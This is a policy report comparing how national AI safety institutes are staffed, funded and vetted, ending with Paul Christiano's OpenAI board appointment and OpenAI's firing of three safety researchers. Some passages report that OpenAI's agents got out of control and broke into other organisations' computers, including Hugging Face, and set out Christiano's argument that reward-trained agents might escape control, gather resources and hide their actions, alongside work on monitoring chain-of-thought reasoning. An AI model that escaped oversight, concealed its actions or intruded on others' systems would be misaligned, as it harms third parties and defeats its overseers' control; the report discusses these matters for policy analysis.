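In May 2024 Singapore's government gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), according to *About Trust Technologies* from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA regulates and promotes Singapore's technology and media industries.

According to its *About Us* page, Singapore's Digital Trust Centre had a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation that began on 1 October 2022. That was 19 months before the centre became the country's AI safety institute. The grant pays for research on "trust technologies" in general, so only part of it is for AI safety.

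Lam directs both the centre and the institute, and is also an associate vice-president of NTU and a professor in its computing college. He led a research centre on privacy-preserving technology from 2018 to 2025 and began advising Interpol part-time on cyber matters in 2020, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025). His career has mostly been in security and privacy at a university, and he did not have to leave the university to take his new role.

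Singapore's institute first chose to work on testing, the safe design of models, content assurance (including how to tell whether AI made an image or text), and governance. Digital Trust Centre's *About us* describes its role as bringing together Singapore's researchers and drawing on the country's existing work in AI testing. IMDA, which has a testing toolkit called AI Verify, was already doing some of that work. Singapore could therefore start with people who had tested AI systems, though mostly not the newest frontier models.

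### Canada

Canada also depends on universities, but it funds researchers across the country instead of a single centre. The initial budget is C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). This is C$10 million a year, or very roughly £5 million.

According to The Logic, more than half of it, C$27 million, goes to CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs the national AI strategy. CIFAR funds projects that bring together computer scientists and social scientists. It also helps the three national AI institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, hire staff scientists to work on safety. These scientists are probably the closest Canadian equivalent to UK AISI's technical staff.

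CIFAR's programme has two directors, Papernot at the Vector Institute and Régis at the Université de Montréal. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) names the council that guides them. (The Canadian and American institutes are both called CAISI in English.) The council's nine other members come from the three AI institutes, the University of British Columbia and the National Research Council, a federal agency, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The council therefore guides spending at institutions where many of its members work. Canada avoids having lab alumni judge their former employers, but its council members may have to withdraw from decisions about their colleagues' grants.

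University researchers have also given Canada a different agenda from Britain's. Elissa Strome, who runs the AI strategy at CIFAR, said when the programme began that it would study immediate problems such as bias and AI-generated disinformation. Three months later, Britain announced that its institute would not focus on bias. Canada has since funded work on a tool to detect foreign interference, on models that memorise private information from their training data, on alignment, and on autonomous chemistry laboratories, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

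Canada's institute funds research and advises on policy, and it has no regulatory powers. In its first annual review, *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026), CIFAR credited the programme's success to its ability to mobilise Canadian researchers. Mobilising researchers is a reasonable goal for a research fund, but it doesn't show whether the government could quickly assemble a team to test an unreleased model.

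### South Korea

South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public body that already employed engineers. The government planned to start with ten ETRI staff and some people on secondment from elsewhere, then hire about 20 more people after 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* described three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology.

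Korea's institute opened with eight people from ETRI. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported a plan to grow to 18 by the following January and eventually to about 30, and noted concerns that the institute was understaffed. Even at full size, its three divisions would have about ten people each if staff were split equally, and one of the three works on policy.

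Applicants for technical jobs apply through ETRI's own recruitment site, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Career*. Shortly before the institute opened, the government in effect removed a salary cap at public research institutes by letting them spend their technology royalties on staff. ETRI stood to benefit most, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. This is the clearest pay reform in any of the six countries, although it is unclear how much of the royalty money has gone to people who test models.

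ETRI's president mentioned Ha Jung-woo as a candidate for director. Ha led an AI centre at Naver, a Korean internet company that develops its own large language models. The government instead chose Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, for a three-year term ending in November 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024). Kim has more than 30 years' experience in security and digital ethics, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*. He promised that the institute would not act as a regulator or hinder Korean companies' expansion abroad. Ha would have brought industry experience, but also closer ties to a company the institute might test.

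Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that he expected a sharp increase in funding for 2026, which would pay for more testing and closer work with partners such as Scale AI. Scale AI is an American company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and Meta owns a large stake in it. An institute with no known lab alumni can therefore still depend partly on a company with ties to a frontier lab.

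### France and India

France and India both spread the work across several organisations. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is a group of existing public bodies, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). AI minister Clara Chappaz announced it on 31 January 2025, according to InDiplomacy. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads it jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise department.

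France's institute, INESIA, has four members. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency, Inria is a computer science research institute, LNE is the national measurement and testing laboratory, and PEReN is a team of data specialists who help regulators examine digital platforms. According to LNE (2025), the laboratory had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years, starting before large chatbots existed, and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Most of those evaluations can't have involved anything like a modern frontier model, but testing one still requires the same skills of choosing a representative sample, repeating the test and estimating the error.

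A researcher at Inria can contribute to INESIA without resigning or moving, and the state doesn't have to create a job or negotiate a new salary. The drawback is that INESIA's two lead departments have to coordinate four organisations that each have their own managers and other duties. France doesn't seem to have named an overall director.

India chose the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of its electronics and IT ministry, to coordinate its institute. In January 2025, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* announced a "hub and spoke" model, in which research institutions and private companies would join a central hub and take on projects. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* had already recommended such a model, partly so that start-ups, universities and civil society groups could help study how AI's harms differ across India's languages and cultures.

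The ministry then invited partners to apply by 9 June 2025. Universities, start-ups, larger companies and government agencies could all apply, according to fundsforNGOs. Each partner must set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the hub assigns each cell's work and can change the assignment later, as IndiaAI explains. The cells act as the institute's technical workforce, but their members work for the partners. A partner company could therefore help write tests for the kind of product it sells, and the hub would have to prevent this when assigning work.

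### Testing a model in several languages

Multilingual testing suits these countries because it depends heavily on people who know the languages, and such people can also be found outside the labs. Native speakers need to write or check the questions because word-for-word translation isn't enough. An English question about telephone fraud might involve a fake call from the tax office, while in a well-known Japanese scam the caller pretends to be the victim's son or grandson and asks for money. A model might refuse to help with the first scam but not recognise the second.

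The international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Joint testing of models was one of its three areas of work, and Japan and Singapore co-chaired the session on evaluation in several languages. The same month, Singapore held a red-teaming challenge on multilingual and multicultural AI, and Japan was one of the main participants. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), the University of Tokyo, Kyoto University and the Japan Deep Learning Association helped to evaluate language models there.

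Much of the Japanese expertise therefore came from outside Japan AISI. NII, one of the institute's five partners, also created data for making the output of Japanese-language models safer and more appropriate. The Cabinet Office said that Japan AISI then supplied this data to other countries under its own name, and gave this as an example of the institute's dependence on others.

Singapore needed fewer intermediaries. IMDA, which has its own testing toolkit, ran the challenge and helps fund the NTU centre that serves as the institute. Neither IMDA nor NTU had to become a new employer of researchers.

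Using NII was probably a good choice, even though the Cabinet Office was right that Japan AISI hadn't built this ability itself. NII's researchers are likely to judge Japanese answers better than an engineer from a Californian lab would. The drawback is that if a foreign institute wants to know why a question produced an odd result, Japan AISI probably has to ask NII, and the staff who pass on the request may have returned to their ministries by the time the next model arrives.

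### Where borrowing people works, and where it doesn't

In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office sorted the world's institutes into three types, hoping to combine the best features of each. In its classification, Britain and the United States develop the ability to evaluate models inside government, the EU and France rely on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source software and their research communities. These types describe the institutes' methods better than their staffing. South Korea and Canada are in the same group, but the Korean institute can direct a researcher at ETRI every day as an employee, whereas a Canadian professor with a grant answers mainly to a university.

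The clearest advantage of these arrangements is independence from American labs. Few of the people who work on them seem likely to hold shares in OpenAI or Anthropic or to be judging former colleagues there. France's arrangement looks the most independent because its members are all public bodies. Japan, South Korea and India work closely with their own technology companies and may find it harder to criticise them than American ones.

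Countries set up institutes quickly when they could use an existing organisation. Singapore gave its centre a second role, and Japan opened its institute within two months. Japan AISI still found that involving many ministries can slow its work. India had to select partners and ask them to set up cells before it had much of a technical workforce. UK AISI sometimes has about a week to test an unreleased model. A permanent team at ETRI could perhaps meet that deadline, but a project funded by a new research grant in Canada could not, because approval would take longer than the lab would allow for testing.

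The lack of lab alumni probably hurts these institutes most in their expertise on frontier models. Staff can download open models and study them thoroughly, but testing an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic requires the company's consent and a skill at elicitation that few university researchers have had the chance to learn on frontier models. Japan AISI is trying to gain that skill by hiring specialists, but it plans to build its testing environment before running evaluations.

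It is much easier for institutes to keep people who never leave their old jobs. A senior lab researcher who joined UK AISI for two years could easily lose more than £1 million in salary and shares. An Inria scientist or a Canadian professor gives up almost nothing by working with their national institute, and anything they learn stays in the country's research system even if they stop working on AI safety. Staff seconded from Japanese ministries also keep their careers, but they are due back after one or two years, so the institute will have to train replacements.

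## Citizenship, security clearance and vetting of lab researchers

Japan borrows officials from its ministries and France draws staff from its public bodies, so neither has often had to decide whether a foreign researcher from an AI lab may work for the government. Britain, the United States and the EU recruit internationally, under citizenship and vetting rules that are much older than AI testing and can exclude researchers who are willing to take a pay cut.

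### Why some of the work needs clearance

Testing whether a model would help a terrorist requires knowing what terrorists lack, and governments classify much of what they know about that. Test results can also be sensitive, because a list of the weapons questions a model answered correctly is useful to an attacker.

The need for staff with security clearance grew after both governments turned their institutes towards national security in 2025. That June, the Department of Commerce put CAISI in charge of unclassified tests only, but CAISI later sought staff who could see classified information. CAISI's job advert *Biologist Lead Large Language Model Chemical Biological Security Evaluations* requires applicants to hold a "TS/SCI" clearance already, because they need "immediate access to classified intelligence". TS/SCI means Top Secret plus access to "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence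 that agencies share only with people approved for that subject. CAISI set the same condition for a post on its cyber team in early 2026. By May that year, its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed some testing on classified systems.

In Britain, classified relationships are mainly the responsibility of the institute's director. According to the AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert, *Director AISI*, the director leads on national security, policy and operations, while a chief research officer of equal rank leads the science. A senior scientist from a lab could therefore run the research without being the main contact for the intelligence agencies.

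### Britain

British law generally bars "aliens" from the civil service, meaning anyone who isn't a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen or a British protected person (a rare status). The bar applies to Americans and Chinese but not to Indians, Canadians or Australians. Europeans with settled status, mostly those who lived in Britain before the end of 2020, can take most posts.

The nationality rules have an exception that suits AI researchers well. According to the Cabinet Office's *Annex A* (2023), a department can issue an "aliens' certificate" if no suitably qualified UK national is available or if the candidate has exceptional qualifications or experience. The certificate lasts five years and the minister can renew it. This is probably how AISI can hire "almost all nationalities" for technical roles, for which it also sponsors visas. Its policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary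 rules.

Only UK nationals may hold "reserved" posts, and no certificate can exempt a foreign applicant from this rule. All jobs at GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 are reserved, and ministers can reserve others that involve those agencies' intelligence. About a quarter of civil service posts are reserved, according to the Cabinet Office's *Nationality rules*.

Vetting is a separate hurdle. The government's *National security vetting* (2024) sets out the levels, of which four matter here:

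| Level | What it opens | What officials check | UK residence AISI expects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Ordinary government information | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None stated | Weeks or less |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Material of value to terrorists, some sites at risk of attack | Also spent convictions and MI5 records | Usually 2 years or more | Target: 85% within 25 days |
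| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to Secret material, occasional supervised access to Top Secret | Also credit and financial history | Usually 2 years or more; normally 5 for one 2026 post | Target: 85% within 25 days |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to Top Secret material | Also a full review of finances, and interviews with the applicant and referees | Usually 10 years or more | Target: 85% within 95 days; can exceed six months |

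The AI Security Institute's adverts from the summer of 2026 set widely different requirements for security clearance, nationality and residence. Researchers on its misuse red team, which attacks models' safeguards, needed only the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), though the institute strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC). It welcomed applicants of any nationality for this role. A security engineer needed Security Check (SC) clearance, which the institute offered to sponsor, but it normally expected five years' residence in the UK. The terms were strictest for leaders of research teams. According to the institute's *Workstream Lead* advert, they needed SC, the department couldn't sponsor a visa, and the standard nationality list applied.

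An American at a lab in California could therefore apply to join the red team but would struggle to get a job leading a research team, where experience of running work at a lab would matter more. But this was a single recruitment campaign, and the institute can make senior appointments in other ways.

In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that the people it wanted normally go from application to onboarding in a week. The Commission let the institute appoint a small number of specialists without open competition, provided the institute interviewed them on technical skills and behaviour, and later raised the limit, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The arrangement speeds up selection but not vetting. Even when the vetting service meets its target, a Security Check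 (SC) can take more than three times as long as these candidates expect the whole hiring process to take.

The vetting service was performing poorly when Ian Hogarth began hiring in 2023. It had been missing its targets since 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. A parliamentary committee complained of "unacceptable delays" in 2023, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*. In April 2024 the government finished a programme to repair the service. In November 2025 Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the service was meeting all its targets, according to Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025).

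### The United States

President Ford's *Executive Order 11935* (1976) limited the competitive service, the main part of the federal civil service, to US citizens and nationals. The rule still stands, and a green card doesn't satisfy it. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, can make exceptions for temporary appointments or "to promote the efficiency of the service in specific cases", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizenship*. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, can also employ non-citizens in the "excepted service", which covers jobs outside the usual competitive rules, according to its *HR Bulletin FY07 071* (2023). Even then, the hire must comply with immigration law and with a ban in Congress's spending bills on paying citizens of many countries, as USAJOBS explains.

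CAISI doesn't seem to have used these exceptions in its public recruitment. It required US citizenship for the post advertised in NIST's *AI Research Scientist (IT Specialist)* (2025). A job site's copy of NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* is labelled "U.S. Citizen Only" and as not offering H-1B visas, the usual work visa for foreign researchers at American labs. It has no label for a security clearance, so at least some of CAISI's research seems open to people without one.

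The government grades background checks by risk. Secret clearances count as moderate risk and Top Secret clearances as high risk. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) found that in the first three months of 2026, the fastest 90% of moderate-risk cases took an average of 85 days from the first form to the final decision, against a target of 40 days. The fastest 90% of high-risk cases took an average of 148 days, against a target of 75.

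About 80% of new staff can start work after a preliminary decision based on fingerprints and a few quick checks, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). In the spring, that decision took about 11 days for moderate-risk positions and 24 days for high-risk ones, although many agencies don't report the figure.

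Only people with a current TS/SCI clearance can apply for CAISI's biology and cyber posts. Few lab researchers hold one unless they came from the military or an intelligence agency. The requirement would exclude a citizen without a clearance even if they had spent ten years at OpenAI testing models for biological risk. The British institute, by contrast, let security engineers apply without a clearance and offered to sponsor the check they had to pass before appointment.

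### The European Union

The AI Office normally hires only citizens of EU member states, regardless of where they live. A French researcher who has lived in San Francisco for ten years is eligible. Since Brexit, the rule has excluded Britons, even those who have lived in Brussels for ten years. That includes most of the people trained at UK AISI, the body in Europe with the most experience of testing frontier models.

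### How much of the pool each rule excludes

No frontier lab seems to publish its researchers' nationalities, so any estimate of the share that the American citizenship rule excludes has to rely on assumptions. If 60% of researchers at labs in the United States were born abroad and a quarter of those have become citizens, the rule excludes 45% of researchers at those labs. If 50% were born abroad and 30% of those have become citizens, it excludes 35%. If 70% were born abroad and 20% of those have become citizens, it excludes 56%.

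For the other rules, suppose that 10% of the same researchers hold an EU passport, 5% meet the nationality rules for a British job and can take it without a visa, and 1% hold a current TS/SCI clearance.

| Rule | Calculation | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| US federal post, citizens only | 60% × 75% | 45% (range 35–56%) |
| US post requiring a current TS/SCI clearance | 100% − 1% | 99% |
| UK technical post open to any nationality | No nationality rule | About 0% |
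| UK post on the standard nationality list, no visa | 100% − 5% | 95% |
| UK post requiring SC and five years' residence | All live in the US | Nearly 100% |
| EU AI Office post | 100% − 10% | 90% |

The American figure is probably the most damaging. Few researchers in California would move to Brussels anyway, but CAISI recruits in San Francisco, so many of the people it can't hire already live nearby. The residence rule is much less severe for researchers at London labs. If a third of them had arrived in the past five years, it would exclude that third.

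A citizenship rule that excludes 45% of 1,000 researchers still leaves 550, which is enough for a small institute like CAISI, with around 30 staff. But an institute may want a particular person, such as one of the few who have led safety testing at a lab. Under the same assumptions, there is a 45% chance that this person isn't a US citizen. The clearance rule is a more serious limit because only ten of the 1,000 would remain eligible.

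### Ways round the rules

The most common solution is to separate the secret work from the rest. Uncleared researchers can build the software, improve the prompts and run the tests, while cleared officials choose the threats and read the sensitive results. Both institutes have worked roughly like this. The National Cyber Security Centre helped UK AISI choose which attacks to test for, and in 2024 National Security Agency experts read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts for the US institute. The drawback is that the researcher who best understands a model's failure may not be allowed to know why the test was important.

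Contractors and nonprofits can employ anyone immigration law allows. METR, for example, tests unreleased models by agreement with the labs, and its staff don't need government appointments. This works for unclassified tests, but for classified ones a contractor's employees need clearance too, and the wait can be longer. According to ClearanceJobs, initial clearances for defence contractors in 2026 took an average of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 days for Secret. These averages cover every case, so they aren't directly comparable with the government-wide figures for the fastest 90%. At both levels, officials took longer to decide a case than to investigate it.

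Security clearance requirements also restrict hiring at research bodies outside the civil service. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised a research job open only to applicants eligible for Security Check (SC) clearance.

NIST also brings in researchers through universities under its Professional Research Experience Program (PREP). In August 2026 it advertised a PREP post for an AI scientist to work on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (*PREP Research Associate*, 2026). PREP's citizenship terms can be looser than those for federal jobs. For example, NIST preferred a US citizen for a PREP post in materials science but did not require one. It is unclear whether CAISI has used PREP to work with foreign researchers from the labs.

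Under the staff exchanges that the British and American governments have promised, UK AISI would go on paying anyone it sent, so a Chinese or French researcher there could in principle work alongside CAISI without a federal appointment. British SC and DV clearances also allow access to certain classified material from other countries, so a cleared Briton could be useful in Washington. But an exchange can't give a foreigner a clearance that neither government would grant. Neither institute has published how many people have been exchanged.

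### Failed hires

There seems to be no public case of an institute losing a named lab researcher because of citizenship or vetting. The best-known rejection, of Collin Burns by the American institute in 2026, was over the company he had worked for.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that the rules do little harm. Jarvis told Parliament in April 2026 that a candidate in Britain who fails vetting after a provisional offer can't take the job but can appeal, and that the government doesn't disclose individual cases (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). An MP complained in October 2025 that recruits to the Barrow shipyard, which builds nuclear submarines, had lost job offers because of vetting delays (Westminster Brief, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). Shipyard workers have an MP to speak for them as a group, but an AI researcher with several offers would probably take another one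 without complaining.

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees American vetting, admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid the process. Among those deterred from applying to the American institute, the largest group is probably foreign researchers who read "US citizenship required". They do not appear in statistics on failed hires.

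## Leave, return and moves back to the labs, 2024 to 2026

Lab researchers who qualify for a government post also have to consider what they will do afterwards. A lab could make the post easier to accept by holding their old job open, but the best-known recruits had all resigned from their labs. Some people who left the institutes joined labs, though rarely the ones they had come from. The most disputed case is that of Paul Christiano, who joined the board that controls OpenAI in September 2026 and kept an advisory post at the American institute that tests OpenAI's models.

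### Leave and unvested shares

A researcher who takes a leave of absence from a lab can work for the government for two years and then return to her old salary. Whether this solves the pay problem depends largely on what the lab does with her unvested shares. Suppose she has £1 million of shares due in equal parts over the next two years. If she resigns, she loses all of them. If the lab pauses the schedule during her leave, she gets the shares two years late, but only if she goes back. If the lab lets the schedule run, she receives £500,000 a year in shares while she tests models for the government, more than three times the top salary at the British institute (UK AISI).

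The terms that cost the researcher least are therefore the worst for the institute's independence. A paused vesting schedule isn't much better, because she still has £1 million waiting at a company whose models she may have to criticise. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in official matters that affect the finances of an organisation with which they have an arrangement about future employment. A right to return would probably count as such an arrangement. Someone on leave from OpenAI would then have to stay out of any test of OpenAI's models, the ones she understands best, and OpenAI's rivals might object if she tested theirs. A fixed-term government contract doesn't solve these problems, because only the lab can promise her a job afterwards.

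Leave is a private agreement, so some lab researchers may have taken it without anyone reporting it, but none of the prominent recruits seems to have done so. Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to join UK AISI, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Geoffrey Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he "left DeepMind" for the institute in December 2023. He started the following April, after family travel and a mathematical project, and doesn't mention being on DeepMind's payroll in between. Christiano joined the American institute in 2024, three years after leaving OpenAI.

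The documented arrangements of this kind involve academics. Yarin Gal kept his Oxford post while he was UK AISI's research director, and Rob Reich advised the American institute on public service leave from Stanford. There is little objection to a professor returning to a university knowing how several companies' unreleased models behave, but a lab's rivals would object if one of its engineers returned with that knowledge, and they might show the institute less in future.

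### Where people went next

| Person | Earlier job | At the institute | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | Director of the US institute, February 2024 to February 2025 | Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic |
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic | Researcher at UK AISI, still there in July 2025 | OpenAI, until about the start of October 2026 |
| Jasmine Wang | Unclear | Researcher at UK AISI, still there in July 2025 | OpenAI, until about the start of October 2026 |
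| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AISI, April 2024 to 2026 | Founded Resolution, a nonprofit |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AISI, from October 2023 | Part-time vice-chair of UK AISI from autumn 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, earlier OpenAI | US institute, from April 2024 | OpenAI Foundation board from September 2026, while still a government adviser |

Kelly, the first director of the American institute, announced her departure on LinkedIn and left on 5 February 2025, a little over two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration. Insurance Journal (2025) credited her with the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She later went to work for Anthropic, according to Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*. She had come from the White House, where she advised President Biden on economic policy, according to TIME,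 so she wasn't returning to a lab.

Her move looks the most like the ordinary revolving door, in which an official deals with a company and then joins it. There is no sign that she favoured Anthropic while in government, and OpenAI signed the same kind of agreement on the same day. Her new title suggests that she works on how people use Anthropic's models, which has no obvious connection to safety testing, though the biography is vague.

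Korbak and Wang both went from UK AISI to OpenAI. In July 2025 they gave the institute as their affiliation on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues. The paper argues that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, reading it offers a fragile chance to catch misbehaviour. Six people from UK AISI and six from OpenAI worked on it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. So OpenAI's leaders already knew Korbak and Wang's work before hiring them, partly through government research.

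Korbak has worked at two labs, with a government job in between. MATS's *Tomek Korbak* lists research on honesty at Anthropic, then on safety cases and AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to) at UK AISI. At OpenAI he monitored AI agents for signs that they were pursuing the wrong goals, which is close to the subject of the 2025 paper. His government job seems to have been one stage in a research career he could have continued at several places.

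### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board on 9 September 2026. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models, and owns a large stake in it. Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the company's board and joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Kolter also sits on the advisory board of UK AISI's alignment fund.

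Christiano gave his reasons in a personal statement the same day. OpenAI had predicted that AI systems might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast was several months to several years. Once AI research is automated, each improvement makes AI systems better at research, which leads to further improvements. He thought six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the industry had made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

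The second half of his argument is about how companies train AI agents. They reward an agent for succeeding at tasks, and it learns to get as much reward as it can. It might find that it gets more reward by escaping human control, gathering resources and hiding what it has done. Researchers had long treated this as a theoretical possibility, but Christiano thought recent incidents at AI companies showed it was more than that. If companies build superintelligent systems without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of them permanently, in which case "most people could die".

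Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. But a frontier lab can do a lot on its own by slowing down, publishing evidence about the risks and how well its safeguards work, and helping to write shared standards. This seems to be the main reason someone in his position would want a board seat. The American institute tests models by agreement and can't tell a company to slow down, whereas a member of OpenAI's safety committee can at least press for it from inside. Christiano doesn't make this comparison himself.

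He said that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices and asked people to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That has become harder in the United States since June 2026, when the American institute stopped publishing its own assessments of models.

OpenAI said it chose Christiano for his technical judgement and his experience in government. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that Christiano's work had focused on the hardest questions about increasingly capable systems. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were good enough, and wanted board members who would challenge prevailing assumptions. The Foundation also linked the appointment to the governance rules that OpenAI adopted when it restructured in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California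 and Delaware had reviewed its plans for a year.

OpenAI also had a publicity reason to appoint someone well known for worrying about AI that month. It was under renewed scrutiny because its agents had got out of control and broken into other organisations' computers without its researchers knowing, as Raj noted in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, and the appointment let it show that it took the problem seriously. But a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have chosen someone who said the same day that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track.

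### What the recusal covers

Christiano remained a senior technical adviser at the American institute, then still called CAISI. The foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that he would recuse himself at CAISI from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

He had little choice about the OpenAI part, because the law on future employers also covers any organisation that a federal employee serves as a director, and the foundation's finances depend heavily on its stake in OpenAI. The second part is broader. Without it, a member of OpenAI's board could have helped to test an unreleased model from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The government recruited Christiano in 2024 to design and run tests of frontier models, but now he can't take part in any. He can still advise on technical standards, for example, or on research methods that don't involve a particular model.

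The recusal restricts only his government work. The foundation announced no matching limit on his board work, such as staying out of the committee's discussions of the government's tests of OpenAI's models. He also still knows what he learned about other companies in more than two years at the institute. His duty of confidentiality presumably continues, but outsiders can't check whether he keeps to it. Neither he nor the foundation mentioned whether he still owns OpenAI shares from his years there, 2017 to 2021.

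### The criticism

The double role attracted criticism at once. *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported a debate about conflicts of interest and noted that Washington had not responded to it. The article overstated the conflict by calling Christiano the head of CAISI, a post he never held. But the objection doesn't depend on his title, because CAISI's job includes testing OpenAI's models and one of its advisers now helps to govern the company.

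A second criticism is that AI companies hire officials to influence the rules. The month before Christiano's appointment, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) described such hiring as one of the industry's tools for getting what it wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". Dardari wrote it for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government.

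Financial News grouped Christiano's appointment with several others. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, as a director in February, and in September it hired Matt Clifford, who had just stepped down as chair of ARIA, Britain's research funding agency. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, also advises Anthropic. In May he was still arguing, in a *New York Times* interview that The Indian Express reprinted, that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework".

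Most of these people had advised on policy or held political jobs, and they are probably valuable to a lab because they know how governments work. Christiano fits this pattern less well. A company that wanted looser rules would get little help from a director who thinks the risk calls for international coordination. The conflict of interest is the stronger complaint, because it would exist whatever he believed, and he could have ended it by giving up the government post.

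Christiano's position doesn't seem to have changed since, but the institute became CAISSI that autumn. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials, whom it didn't name, would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Christiano is unlikely to be one of them, because the move was meant to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions about AI, and he would have to stay out of many of those decisions.

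### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October, less than a month after Christiano joined its safety committee. All three had worked at outside testing organisations, Korbak and Wang at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research. OpenAI said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

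Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking any intellectual property.

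The three wrote an open letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including Christiano's committee. They said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor, and said Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for backing out.

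OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything the letter described, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed with the letter about preserving people's ability to monitor models, according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It isn't possible to tell from the public evidence who is right, because OpenAI has kept the details of its findings private and the researchers can describe only what they were accused of.

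Besides his committee seat, Christiano has a link to the dispute through METR, which began inside his Alignment Research Center. He might therefore be the board member who best understands what an evaluator needs to know, and also the one OpenAI's managers could most easily accuse of taking METR's side.

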